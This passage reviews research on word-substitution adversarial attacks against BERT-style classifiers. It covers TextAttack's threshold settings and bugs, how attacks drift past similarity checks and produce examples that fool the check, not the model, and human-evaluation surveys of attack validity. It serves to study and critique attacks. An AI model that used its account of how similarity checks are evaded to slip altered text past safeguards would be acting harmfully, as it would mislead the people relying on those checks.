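A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Unusual wording raises perplexity, so an attack can reject versions of the text that raise it too much.

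A check that takes less computation scores only the replaced word. Morris used the language model GPT-2 and allowed the log-probability at that position to fall by at most 2, so the new word could be up to e², or about 7.4, times less likely than the old one. TextAttack's GPT-2 check uses only the words before the replacement, so it can't detect a clash with what follows. For example, "She made a powerful" is a natural start to a sentence, but "powerful" is the wrong word if the next words are "cup of coffee".

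Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, wanted a fluency score for comparing attacks. They first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, but it rated word salad from one attack as very acceptable. They then turned to a language model called XLNet and computed

log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8,

where P(s) is the probability of the sentence and |s| its length. Longer sentences are always less probable, and the denominator offsets this. The difference between the scores of the original and altered texts shows how much fluency the attack cost.

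All these fluency scores measure how likely a text is, not whether it keeps its meaning. Xu and colleagues also argue that no automatic score can determine whether a change preserves the label, because people have to judge that. In their example, replacing "good" with "tolerable" leaves a review looking much the same but may reverse its sentiment.

### The default thresholds

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, ran four attacks through TextAttack instead of the original code, with these settings:

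| Attack | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | What the sentence check compares | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15 words, with the previous version | Part of speech |
| PWWS | None | None | – | None |
| BERT-Attack | None | 0.2 | Full text, with the original | 40% of words |
| BAE | None | 0.936 | 15 words, with the original | Part of speech |

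Several of these settings differ from those in the original papers. The TextFooler paper gives 0.7 as the word threshold, but TextAttack's developers found that the released code uses 0.5, which allows many more candidate words.

The figure of 0.878 comes from a programming mistake. The TextFooler code was meant to compute an angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors, but it left out the division by π and computed 1 − θ. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 therefore limited the angle to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, whose cosine is 0.878. With the correct formula, the same threshold would have allowed angles of up to 90 degrees, so the mistake made the check much stricter.

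BAE's code is based on TextFooler's and has the same mistake, a missing π. Its paper gives a threshold of 0.8, so the code requires an angle of at most 0.2 radians, or a cosine of at least 0.980. TextAttack's developers converted the 0.8 to an angular similarity of 1 − 0.2/π, or 0.936, but their version of BAE applies that number as a cosine, which makes it more lenient than the original code. Their version is stricter in another way, because it compares each altered text with the original, while BAE's developers said their code compares it with the text just before the latest swap. Success rates for "BAE" in later papers may therefore come from a rather different attack than the one Garg and Ramakrishnan tested.

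BERT-Attack's developers told TextAttack's developers that they filtered texts by similarity after the attack had finished, with a minimum score of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI. TextAttack's developers chose 0.2 for all datasets. That threshold rules out very little, because two texts that share most of their words nearly always score far higher.

### How TextFooler drifts away from the original

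An attack that changes several words can compare each new version with either the original text or the most recent altered version, according to TextAttack's *Constraints API Reference*. Jin and colleagues wrote that TextFooler compares each candidate with the original text, but their pseudocode and TextAttack's reimplementation both compare it with the most recent altered version.

TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose it replaces three words, and each replacement turns the sentence vector by 0.5 radians, the most that a cosine threshold of 0.878 allows. If all three turns were in the same direction, the final text would be 1.5 radians from the original, a cosine of 0.07. Real swaps won't all turn the vector in the same direction, but TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News story,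 so the meaning can still drift far from the original. In one story that Chiang and Lee reproduce, "after talks with stricken parent firm Federal Mogul" became "after chatter with bereaved parenting corporations Canada Mogul".

Hauser and colleagues measured how much this mattered. They fine-tuned BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, then attacked 1,000 test texts from each:

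| Version of TextFooler | Success rate on AG News | Success rate on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence check | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Comparison with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Comparison with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |

In its usual form, the sentence check lowered the success rate by only four percentage points on AG News and one on Yelp. When the check used the same threshold but a fixed point of comparison, TextFooler failed on three quarters of the AG News stories. Most of its successes on that dataset therefore depended on drift.

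The corrected rate of 25% is the share of texts for which TextFooler found an alteration that USE scored as similar enough. It doesn't measure BERT's true fragility, because USE may accept alterations that change the meaning or reject good ones. Hauser and colleagues found that readers were more likely to accept a swap when its word and sentence scores were higher, so the scores carry some information. But of the four attacks, BAE had the highest sentence threshold and no word threshold, and readers rated its replacements worst.

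### Are the replacements synonyms?

Chiang and Lee examined the replacement words in a public collection of adversarial examples that other researchers generated with TextAttack. They started with the PWWS attack, which can replace "recommend" in a film review with "urge", a synonym only in the sense of pushing for something.

Chiang and Lee used a program to predict each original word's sense from its sentence, then looked up whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. They checked 26,600 replacements in 4,140 AG News stories where PWWS had fooled BERT. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, and about 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as another tense of a verb. In one story, PWWS changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" and replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a passage about a scientist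 analysing a politician's blood.

An appendix to the same paper gives slightly different figures for what appear to be the same 26,600 words: 16.2% matched, 73.2% mismatched, and 6.7% in a leftover category missing from the main text. Chiang and Lee don't explain the difference. By either set of figures, at most about a fifth of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense.

They then looked at the other sources of candidates. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News stories, and generated 30 candidates for each from the counter-fitted embeddings and from BERT. On average, the 30 candidates broke down like this:

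| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings (as in TextFooler) | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT with the word hidden (as in BAE) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT with nothing hidden (as in BERT-Attack) | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

About one in five lists of 30 neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings contained a synonym in the right sense. For "team", in a story about a private space flight, the neighbours included "squad" and "group" but also "appliance", "chore" and "computers".

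Judged by their share of synonyms and word forms, the words that passed TextFooler's checks were no better than words drawn at random from its poor list of candidates. Among the 49,510 replacements TextFooler made when it fooled BERT on AG News, 0.8% were synonyms in the right sense, 3.3% were synonyms in another sense and 5.0% were forms of the same word. The corresponding shares of the candidate list are 0.7%, 3.4% and 5.2%. The search may be partly responsible, since it looks for words that fool the model, and a close synonym is probably less likely to do that.

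### Testing the checks one by one

To find out why the checks missed so many bad replacements, Chiang and Lee tested them separately. They first measured how well a threshold on the cosine similarity between words could separate right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad replacement. They scored this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. A perfect check scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

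| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The check catches antonyms and unrelated words well but is weak on wrong senses. The score of 0.433 is below chance because different forms of the same word, such as "vote" and "voted", tend to have more similar vectors than real synonyms do. Raising the threshold therefore favours these forms, which are often ungrammatical in the original word's place.

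The sentence check has different weaknesses. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words per story, all of one kind, and measured Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) similarity in 15-word windows. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and right-sense synonyms scored no higher than wrong-sense ones. Even with up to ten random common words swapped in, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Comparing whole texts instead of windows raised the scores further.

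This is a particular problem for BAE because its candidates sometimes include antonyms. BAE has no word-similarity check to catch them and relies on the sentence check, which misses them.

Replacing USE with a better encoder helps only a little. Chiang and Lee tried four others. Two small models fine-tuned on sentence-similarity ratings were better than USE on average at separating antonyms from synonyms. Chiang and Lee describe word-sense results for only one of these two, and it still had trouble telling right senses from wrong ones. The largest of the four, with 420 million parameters, did not work as a filter.

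To test the grammar check, they took 1,039 AG News texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. Even if every reported error was one of these verbs, it missed more than three quarters of them. It found nothing wrong with a headline that began "IBM to hires even more new workers".

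These weaknesses can reinforce one another. TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, uses LanguageTool and similarity thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98, which Morris and colleagues set from human judgements. The high thresholds favour other forms of the same word, and LanguageTool often fails to detect ungrammatical ones. Chiang and Lee found many such swaps in TFAdjusted's output, including a headline in which "Chavez Recall Vote" had become "Chavez Recall Voted". TFAdjusted's change from "film" to "films" also swaps one form of a word for another, but it is grammatical.

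### Is WordNet a fair standard?

Chiang and Lee count a replacement as good only if WordNet lists it as a synonym in the right sense. This test may be too strict, because a word can be a reasonable replacement without being a listed synonym. In the SNLI example where "beach" became "shore", many readers would accept the change even though the words differ slightly in meaning. The program that guesses word senses also makes mistakes, any of which can put a replacement in the wrong category.

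Gaps in WordNet can't explain why so few of PWWS's replacements match the original word's sense, because PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet. But that result depends heavily on the sense-guessing program, since about 95% of the replacements were synonyms in one sense or another. Mistakes about senses hardly matter for the counter-fitted embeddings, where a list of 30 words would contain only 1.23 synonyms on average even if every sense counted. That result depends on how many of the other 27 words are acceptable, which Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge. They argue that a replacement must at least be a WordNet synonym, and their printed examples do contain a lot of nonsense, but a few examples can't show what percentage of the words is unacceptable.

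Hauser and colleagues' ratings allow a rough comparison because they didn't involve WordNet. Workers saw 100 replacements from each attack in context and rated whether each change preserved the meaning. For PWWS, 13% of replacements had an average rating above "somewhat agree", close to the 16% to 20% that Chiang and Lee found. For TextFooler, 24% did, far more than Chiang and Lee's 0.8%, so WordNet seems much too strict a standard for that attack. But about three quarters of TextFooler's replacements still fell short of that rating, so the conclusion that most of them are bad still holds.

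Checking substitutions against WordNet can also let bad ones through. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that a synonym in the right sense may still not fit the words around it.

### Examples that fool the check instead of the model

When a sentence encoder scores a text above the attack's similarity threshold even though its meaning has changed, the attack counts the encoder's mistake as the target model's. Morris calls such texts second-order adversarial examples. In one of them, the premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" becomes "Two women are standing down". The target model correctly switches from entailment to contradiction. But USE gives the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with a lower threshold would count this as a success.

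Trying many replacements makes an attack more likely to find a bad one that a check wrongly accepts. Suppose a check has a 5% chance of accepting each bad replacement, independently of the others. If the attack tries 50 bad replacements for a text, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A check that seems accurate on a random sample of replacements can therefore still fail on most of the texts an attack works on.

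Morris built two attacks to measure how well a check resists this. The first is an ordinary attack on a classifier that swaps in WordNet synonyms and must keep the similarity score above a threshold ε. The second targets the similarity score instead. It replaces at least three words with antonyms, which almost certainly changes the meaning, and tries to keep the score above ε. Both attacks use the GPT-2 check to keep the replacements plausible.

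Lowering ε step by step makes both attacks succeed more often. The constraint robustness curve plots the success rate of the ordinary attack against that of the antonym attack over all these thresholds. With a good check, the ordinary attack already succeeds often at thresholds where the antonym attack still fails, so the curve rises steeply and has a large area under it. Morris divides this area by the largest area possible, given the highest success rate each attack reaches:

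ACCS = area / (highest ordinary rate × highest antonym rate).

ACCS stands for Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic. If the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 70% and 30%, ACCS is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3), or 0.5. A useless check, which lets in all the antonym examples at a single threshold, scores 0.

Morris compared USE with BERTScore, which matches the two texts word by word using BERT's vectors. The test covered nine classifiers, with 100 texts per attack. These are the ACCS values with BERT as the target model:

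| Dataset | BERTScore | USE |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.590 | 0.730 |
| SST-2 | 0.290 | 0.423 |
| MR | 0.382 | 0.383 |

USE scored higher than BERTScore for all nine classifiers, though the difference is negligible on MR with BERT. The ranking may depend on how the test is designed. BERTScore did better than USE at recognising paraphrases in a dataset of deliberately confusing sentence pairs, and on a set of SNLI sentences in which Morris had replaced words with synonyms or antonyms. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and USE at judging larger ones. The antonym attack had to change at least three words, which would favour USE.

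At any threshold, the ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris took this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the target model. But the two attacks have different tasks, and finding three words with plausible antonyms is harder than finding a synonym or two, so the ratio of their success rates doesn't show what share of an ordinary attack's successes is valid. Those successes are real errors only if the WordNet synonyms preserve the meaning, which Chiang and Lee's later audit of PWWS makes doubtful.

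Morris also cites the earlier study by Morris and colleagues as evidence that people found the meaning preserved about 65% of the time. That study reports average ratings of 3.28 out of 5 for TextFooler and 2.70 for Genetic. The first is about 65% of the maximum rating, but that doesn't mean 65% of the texts kept their meaning. Morris and colleagues counted a text as preserving the meaning only if it was rated at least 4 ("agree"), and both averages are well below that.

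## How do researchers ask people whether an altered text is acceptable?

Automatic checks miss many bad substitutions, so researchers who propose an attack usually also have people read some of its output. The ratings depend heavily on how researchers ask. Jin and colleagues had two volunteers compare TextFooler's altered film-review sentences with the originals, and the average similarity rating was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues asked paid workers a different question about the same attack on the same dataset, and the average answer was 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to "not sure" than to "agree".

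### What people have to judge

The simplest method is to ask people to classify the altered text, which shows whether the alteration preserves the label. Jin and colleagues' judges gave the altered and original texts the same class 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

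These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, because people sometimes disagree with a dataset's labels even on unaltered text. Zang and colleagues had workers classify film-review sentences from SST-2. The workers chose the dataset's label for 90.0% of the unaltered sentences and for 65.5% to 74.5% of the altered ones, depending on the attack and the target model. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) reports human accuracies of 90% on original AG News stories and 81% on altered ones. About half of the errors on the altered stories would therefore probably have occurred without the alterations.

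Class judgements can also show whether loosening an attack's rules helps it find more real mistakes. When Zang and colleagues relaxed Genetic's limits on candidates, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successes that kept their label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two gives the share of attacked sentences where the attack fooled the model and kept the label. That share went from 49% to 47%, so the looser attack found no more real mistakes. Against an older type of network, the same calculation gives a rise from 44% to 54%, so relaxing the rules can sometimes help.

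The answer options also limit what annotators can report. In *SemAttack* (2022), annotators chose between the correct class and the wrong class the attack targeted. A random guess is right half the time, and a reader who thinks a news story now belongs under a third topic can't say so. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), workers rated sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). A graded scale can show that a review's sentiment has weakened but not reversed, as when "tolerable" replaces "good".

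Asking people to classify a text can't show whether a fact has changed, for example if Wednesday becomes Thursday in a story. Most studies therefore also ask about meaning, and usually about grammar or naturalness. Jin and colleagues' judges rated the grammar of unaltered MR sentences at 4.22 out of 5 and altered ones at 4.01. Morris and colleagues instead recommend showing judges both versions and asking whether the changes introduced errors.

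To measure naturalness, some researchers ask people whether a person or a computer produced the text. Meng and Wattenhofer's workers rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had replaced some words. Altered IMDB reviews scored 3.14 and unaltered ones scored 2.59. People who know that some of the texts are altered become suspicious of the unaltered ones too.

### What people see

Readers can judge which class an altered text belongs to and how natural it sounds without seeing the original, which would reveal the answer. To judge whether the meaning has changed, they need both texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, the largest survey of this kind, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked each of 378 participants first to judge texts in isolation and later to compare a different set of altered texts with their originals.

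Even with both texts in view, people miss changes in a long review. Meng and Wattenhofer tested this by asking workers to rate the similarity of two identical texts, which should always score 5:

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Identical texts | Original and altered text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 4.96 | 3.29 | 1.67 |
| IMDB | 258 | 4.13 | 3.40 | 0.73 |

Judging from the altered texts alone, the attack seems to have done about the same damage to AG News and IMDB. Compared with a control of identical texts, it did more than twice as much damage to AG News as to IMDB, which makes sense because it replaced roughly 15% of the words in AG News and 3% in IMDB. Few other attack papers include such a control.

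Highlighting the changes saves people from searching for them. Morris and colleagues marked every character that differed between the two versions. Hauser and colleagues extracted an 11-word fragment around each swap and highlighted the replaced word. Both methods suit questions about meaning, but they would spoil a test of naturalness because ordinary readers don't see the changes highlighted.

### Who the judges are and how researchers combine their answers

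Most of the surveys in the attack papers had very few participants. Dyrmishi and colleagues list two for TextFooler, three each for BAE, BERT-Attack and SememePSO, five for CLARE, six for PWWS and 20 for Genetic. Some of these figures appear to be the number of judges per text rather than the total number of participants. For example, the list gives ten for Morris and colleagues, who collected ten answers per text from a pool of online workers and limited how many texts each worker could label.

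The samples were also small. Jin and colleagues used 100 texts per task, so chance alone can move a result of 92% by about five percentage points in either direction. Zang and colleagues used 200 per attack, and even then the difference between Genetic and PWWS against BERT was not statistically significant. Among the altered texts that fooled BERT, 74.5% of Genetic's and 66.5% of PWWS's kept their original label.

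Jin and colleagues used judges who were native English speakers with a university-level education and had passed a test batch. Many other studies hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating and accepted only workers who had completed over 5,000 tasks with an approval rate above 99%. In hindsight, they recommended mixing in easy questions with known answers and rejecting the work of workers who got them wrong.

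In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. Some may have judged only whether both words fit the same context, so the researchers added a note and an example to explain the task. They also included test pairs, such as "sofa" and "couch", which workers should accept, and "help" and "hindrance", which they should reject.

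Researchers often combine readers' class judgements by majority vote, which hides disagreement. If each reader has an 80% chance of choosing the original class, independently of the others, a majority of three chooses it 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Alzantot and colleagues counted individual answers, so their 92.3% isn't comparable with a majority-vote score. Meng and Wattenhofer used votes but counted an AG News story as misclassified if no class won a majority, so some of the "errors" on altered stories may only be disagreements among readers.

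Researchers usually average ratings, but people use the scales differently. *Breaking BERT* (2021) covers attacks on models that find names in text. Its two judges of news sentences reached a weighted kappa of 0.353, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For biomedical sentences, the value was 0.177. One news judge gave unaltered sentences an average grammar rating of 3.51, lower than the 3.68 the other gave sentences with altered context. Because agreement was so limited, the paper reports each judge's ratings separately. Both news judges still rated the sentences with altered context lower than the originals.

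### Xu and colleagues' guidelines

Xu and colleagues tried to standardise the procedure in 2020. A good adversarial example, in their view, has to fool the classifier, resemble the original, read naturally and keep its label. They turned the last three requirements into questions:

| Question | Answers | Original shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the altered text a good paraphrase of the original? | Yes, somewhat, no | Yes |
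| How natural does it read? | Natural, somewhat, very unnatural | No |
| What is its sentiment? | Positive, negative, cannot tell | No |

Workers start with a quiz of ten questions whose answers the researchers know, and only those who get at least 80% right may continue. Every later page of ten questions includes another question with a known answer, and workers must maintain at least 80% accuracy. The researchers also ask workers the second and third questions about 50 unaltered texts, as a baseline.

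Before comparing attacks, Xu and colleagues adjust each one until it lowers the classifier's accuracy to about the same level. Otherwise a weak attack that changes very little would win on quality. They tried the procedure on Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, with an older recurrent network as the target model and 50 altered texts per attack. At an accuracy of about 70%, the results for TextFooler and for HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients, were:

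| Texts | Good paraphrase | Natural | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 72% | 86% | 6% |
| TextFooler | 74% | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| HotFlip | 13% | 48% | 57% | 27% |

TextFooler's texts read as naturally as real reviews, but the share of answers giving the opposite sentiment was more than three times as high for them as for real reviews. Asking only about naturalness would not have revealed this. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the review. The attacks don't account for every mismatch, though, since 14% of the answers about unaltered reviews also failed to give the original sentiment.

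### Morris and colleagues' survey

Morris and colleagues tested whether two leading attacks met their own requirements. They ran TextFooler against BERT and Genetic against an LSTM, and drew 100 successful examples at random for each combination of attack and dataset. Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, in random order, with the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

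An altered text needed an average rating of at least 4, or "agree", to count as preserving meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and Genetic's 2.70. TextFooler scored highest on IMDB (3.41) and lowest on Yelp (3.05). In one failure, it changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

An average of 3.28 doesn't mean that most people thought the meaning had changed. If seven judges agree that the meaning is preserved and three disagree, the average is 3.4 and the text fails. The judges were divided, with an average of only 5.09 out of ten picking the most popular of the five answers. We also can't tell from the averages what share of TextFooler's texts reached 4.

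TextFooler's low ratings must mostly reflect its texts rather than careless workers, since workers were evidently willing to give high ratings when the changes were mild. When Morris and colleagues repeated the survey with TFAdjusted, their stricter version of TextFooler, the altered texts averaged 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR. Carelessness could still have lowered the ratings somewhat, since even identical IMDB reviews averaged only 4.13 for similarity in Meng and Wattenhofer's control.

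In a separate task, workers saw a shuffled mix of original and altered MR sentences and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%:

| Text | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 814 | 186 |
| Altered by TextFooler | 430 | 570 |

People caught 57% of the altered sentences and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals. When they called a sentence altered, they were right three times out of four. Some changes were obvious, such as "Gargantuan character interaction" for "Great character interaction". With TFAdjusted, accuracy fell to 58.8%. The test covered only MR because longer texts take too much time to judge, so it doesn't show how noticeable the changes are in a full-length review.

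Morris and colleagues had also used people to choose TFAdjusted's thresholds. Workers first rated whether swapping one word for another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, which led to the minimum word similarity of 0.9. The researchers then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98 because judges on average agreed that those texts kept their meaning. Hauser and colleagues object that these thresholds reject every good swap that scores below them, and their own workers accepted quite a few such swaps.

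### Why "similar" gets more approval than "same meaning"

Mechanical Turk has a ready-made form for rating how similar two sentences are. Morris and colleagues advise against it, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. "Lock the door before you leave" and "Lock the door after you leave" differ by only one word, but they are different instructions. A word-level attack leaves most of the text unchanged, so its output will almost always be rated as similar, whether or not the meaning has changed. Hauser and colleagues add that people who compare two long documents won't pay attention to the details.

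The published ratings fit this explanation. In the table below, 0 stands for the worst answer on each scale and 1 for the best:

| Attack | Asked about similarity | Asked about preserved meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 0.59 (Alzantot and colleagues) | 0.43 (Morris and colleagues) |
| TextFooler on MR | 0.91 (Jin and colleagues) | 0.59 (Morris and colleagues) |
| Attacks using WordNet synonyms | 0.57–0.60 (Meng and Wattenhofer) | 0.28 (Hauser and colleagues) |

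Alzantot and colleagues reported a raw similarity rating of 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). They called this a small difference, although it is much closer to the middle of the scale (2.5) than to "very similar".

The wording can't account for the whole gap. The studies also used different judges and target models, and Hauser and colleagues had people rate single swaps instead of whole texts. The number of options may matter just as much. Jin and colleagues offered only "similar", "ambiguous" and "dissimilar", scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, so a reader who noticed a slight change of meaning had little choice but to round up to "similar". *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) uses the same three values and reports an average of 0.92 on IMDB for an attack with PWWS's candidates. Meng and Wattenhofer's workers, who used a five-point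 scale, gave WordNet synonyms a far lower score of 0.60.

People asked about meaning can also answer favourably. In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020), 34 computer-science students and researchers judged whether pairs of texts had the same meaning, and they said yes 85% of the time. The attack was different, so its changes may simply have been better.

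### Hauser and colleagues' survey

Hauser and colleagues asked workers to judge one swap at a time. Workers rated how much they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 5 for "somewhat agree" and 6 for "agree". For each of four attacks on BERT, ten workers rated each of 100 pairs of original and replacement words without any context. Five workers rated each of another 100 swaps per attack, shown in 11-word fragments.

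| Attack | Average, words alone | Reached 5, words alone | Average, in context | Reached 5, in context | Reached 6, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% | 2% |

Every average rating is below 4, the neutral answer. PWWS scores more than a point lower when workers see the context, because its WordNet synonyms often match the wrong sense of the word. BERT-Attack and BAE, which use BERT to find words that fit the sentence, score slightly higher in context but still rank lowest.

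With only 100 swaps per attack, TextFooler's 24% could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%. Even 33% is a minority, even though "somewhat agree" is a lenient standard.

### From single swaps to whole texts

Attacks usually replace several words, so Hauser and colleagues had to work out what the ratings imply for complete texts. They call an attack valid if every one of its swaps is valid, and estimate the share of successful attacks that meet this standard as

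P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) × p(valid)^i,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, and p(valid) is the share of swaps that workers accept. For TextFooler, p(valid) is 0.24 if a swap needs an average rating of 5. The chance that all the swaps pass then shrinks very quickly:

| Words changed | Chance that every swap passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
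| 5 | 0.08% |
| 10 | Less than one in a million |

The total therefore depends almost entirely on how many attacks change just one or two words. Hauser and colleagues report that 26% of TextFooler's adversarial examples from the Yelp training set changed one or two words, as did 11% of those from AG News. If half of these examples changed one word and half changed two, they contribute 0.13 × 24% + 0.13 × 5.8%, or 3.9%, on Yelp. The other 74% changed at least three words, so they add at most 0.74 × 1.4%, or 1.0%. On this assumption, the valid share is between 3.9% and 4.9% on Yelp, and the same calculation gives 1.6% to 2.9% on AG News.

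Hauser and colleagues estimate that around 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid. Their estimate is slightly lower for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE, so they conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid.

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. But some sentences have many words with good synonyms and others have none, so good swaps probably cluster. In the extreme case, each text's swaps would be either all good or all bad. If good and bad texts also had the same number of swaps, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid, six times the published estimate. Most would still fail, and BAE could not get above 3%.

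Hauser and colleagues admit that the swaps aren't independent but argue that their estimate is, if anything, too high. One of their reasons is that every attack except PWWS picks its last swap for similarity to the original, which makes that swap milder than the others. But this may instead make the estimate slightly too low. When an attack changes only one word, that swap is also the last, so single swaps should be better than average, and they supply most of the 4%. If 40% of them passed instead of 24%, their contribution on Yelp would rise from 3.1% to 5.2%.

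Their other reason is that readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is acceptable by itself. This is plausible, but they present it as an assumption, and their workers rated only one swap at a time. Morris and colleagues had people rate whole texts, and the results don't support the assumption. On the same 0-to-1 scale as before, TextFooler's complete texts scored 0.57 and its single swaps only 0.41. The two surveys used different workers and partly different datasets. Still, if each additional bad swap made readers less likely to accept a text, as the formula assumes, the whole texts should have scored lower.

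The most questionable assumption is that one bad swap makes the whole text invalid. If a text with three swaps could still pass with one bad swap, its chance of passing would rise from 1.4% to 14.5%. A long review can still be acceptable with one odd word, though a single bad swap can also reverse its meaning.

Even an attack that fails this test may have exposed a real error. Hauser and colleagues asked only about meaning, and a text can keep its label when its exact meaning changes. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 69% of the answers still gave TextFooler's altered reviews their original sentiment. If readers still see the original sentiment, a classifier that changes its label has made a mistake, even if the paraphrase is clumsy. The 96% to 99% figure therefore estimates how many successful attacks contain at least one bad swap. The share in which the model's new answer was right is likely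 to be much smaller.

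## What did the largest survey of readers find?

Dyrmishi and colleagues came closer to measuring how often the model's new answer is right, because they asked readers what sentiment each altered text expressed as well as whether it kept its meaning. Their 378 participants chose the original sentiment 71.86% of the time for altered reviews and 88.78% of the time for unaltered ones. They also labelled 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the unaltered ones as computer-altered.

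### How the survey worked

Dyrmishi and colleagues used TextAttack to run nine attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers for IMDB, MR and Yelp. The attacks were PWWS, TextFooler, SememePSO, BAE, BERT-Attack, CLARE, FGA (a faster version of Genetic), IGA (which also uses an evolutionary search) and a greedy attack by Kuleshov and colleagues. They produced 25,283 texts that fooled a classifier. For the survey, the researchers used only texts of at most 50 words and grouped them by the share of words changed, in steps of five percentage points up to 40%. They sampled at most 50 texts per attack from each group, for a total of 3,168.

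They recruited 178 participants through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks, and the other 200 through Prolific, a platform for paid surveys. Of the 378, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency. The introduction defined computer-altered text as text in which a program had replaced some words with others. It didn't mention that the replacements were supposed to be synonyms. The questionnaire had three parts:

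| Part | What each person saw | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time | Is it positive or negative? Does it respect grammar rules? How clear is the meaning? Is it human-written or computer-altered? If altered, which words? |
| 2 | Four more altered reviews, with the number of changed words | Which words are they? |
| 3 | The same four reviews next to the originals | Did the changes add grammar errors? Did they preserve the meaning? |

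Each person saw one text from each attack. The researchers meant to spread the texts evenly across levels of alteration, but their breakdown of the answers shows that heavily altered texts were strongly over-represented. In 63% of the 1,656 judgements of altered reviews in the first part, the attack had changed more than a fifth of the words, and in 27% it had changed more than 35%. TextFooler changed an average of 16.7% of the words in Jin and colleagues' MR experiment, so many of the survey's texts were more heavily altered than an attack's typical output.

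For sentiment and suspicion, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared percentages with proportion tests. For the ratings, they used the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the answers. They used Pearson correlations to test the effect of the amount of alteration, and a significance level of 0.01 throughout. Two of the published Mann-Whitney results have Z values of −73 and −412, but with this many answers Z can't go beyond about 60 in either direction. The p-values next to them are plausible, so the Z values are probably misprints. The tests also treat all answers as independent, although each person gave several.

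### Which attacks kept the sentiment?

The attacks differed far more in whether they kept the sentiment than in whether they looked suspicious:

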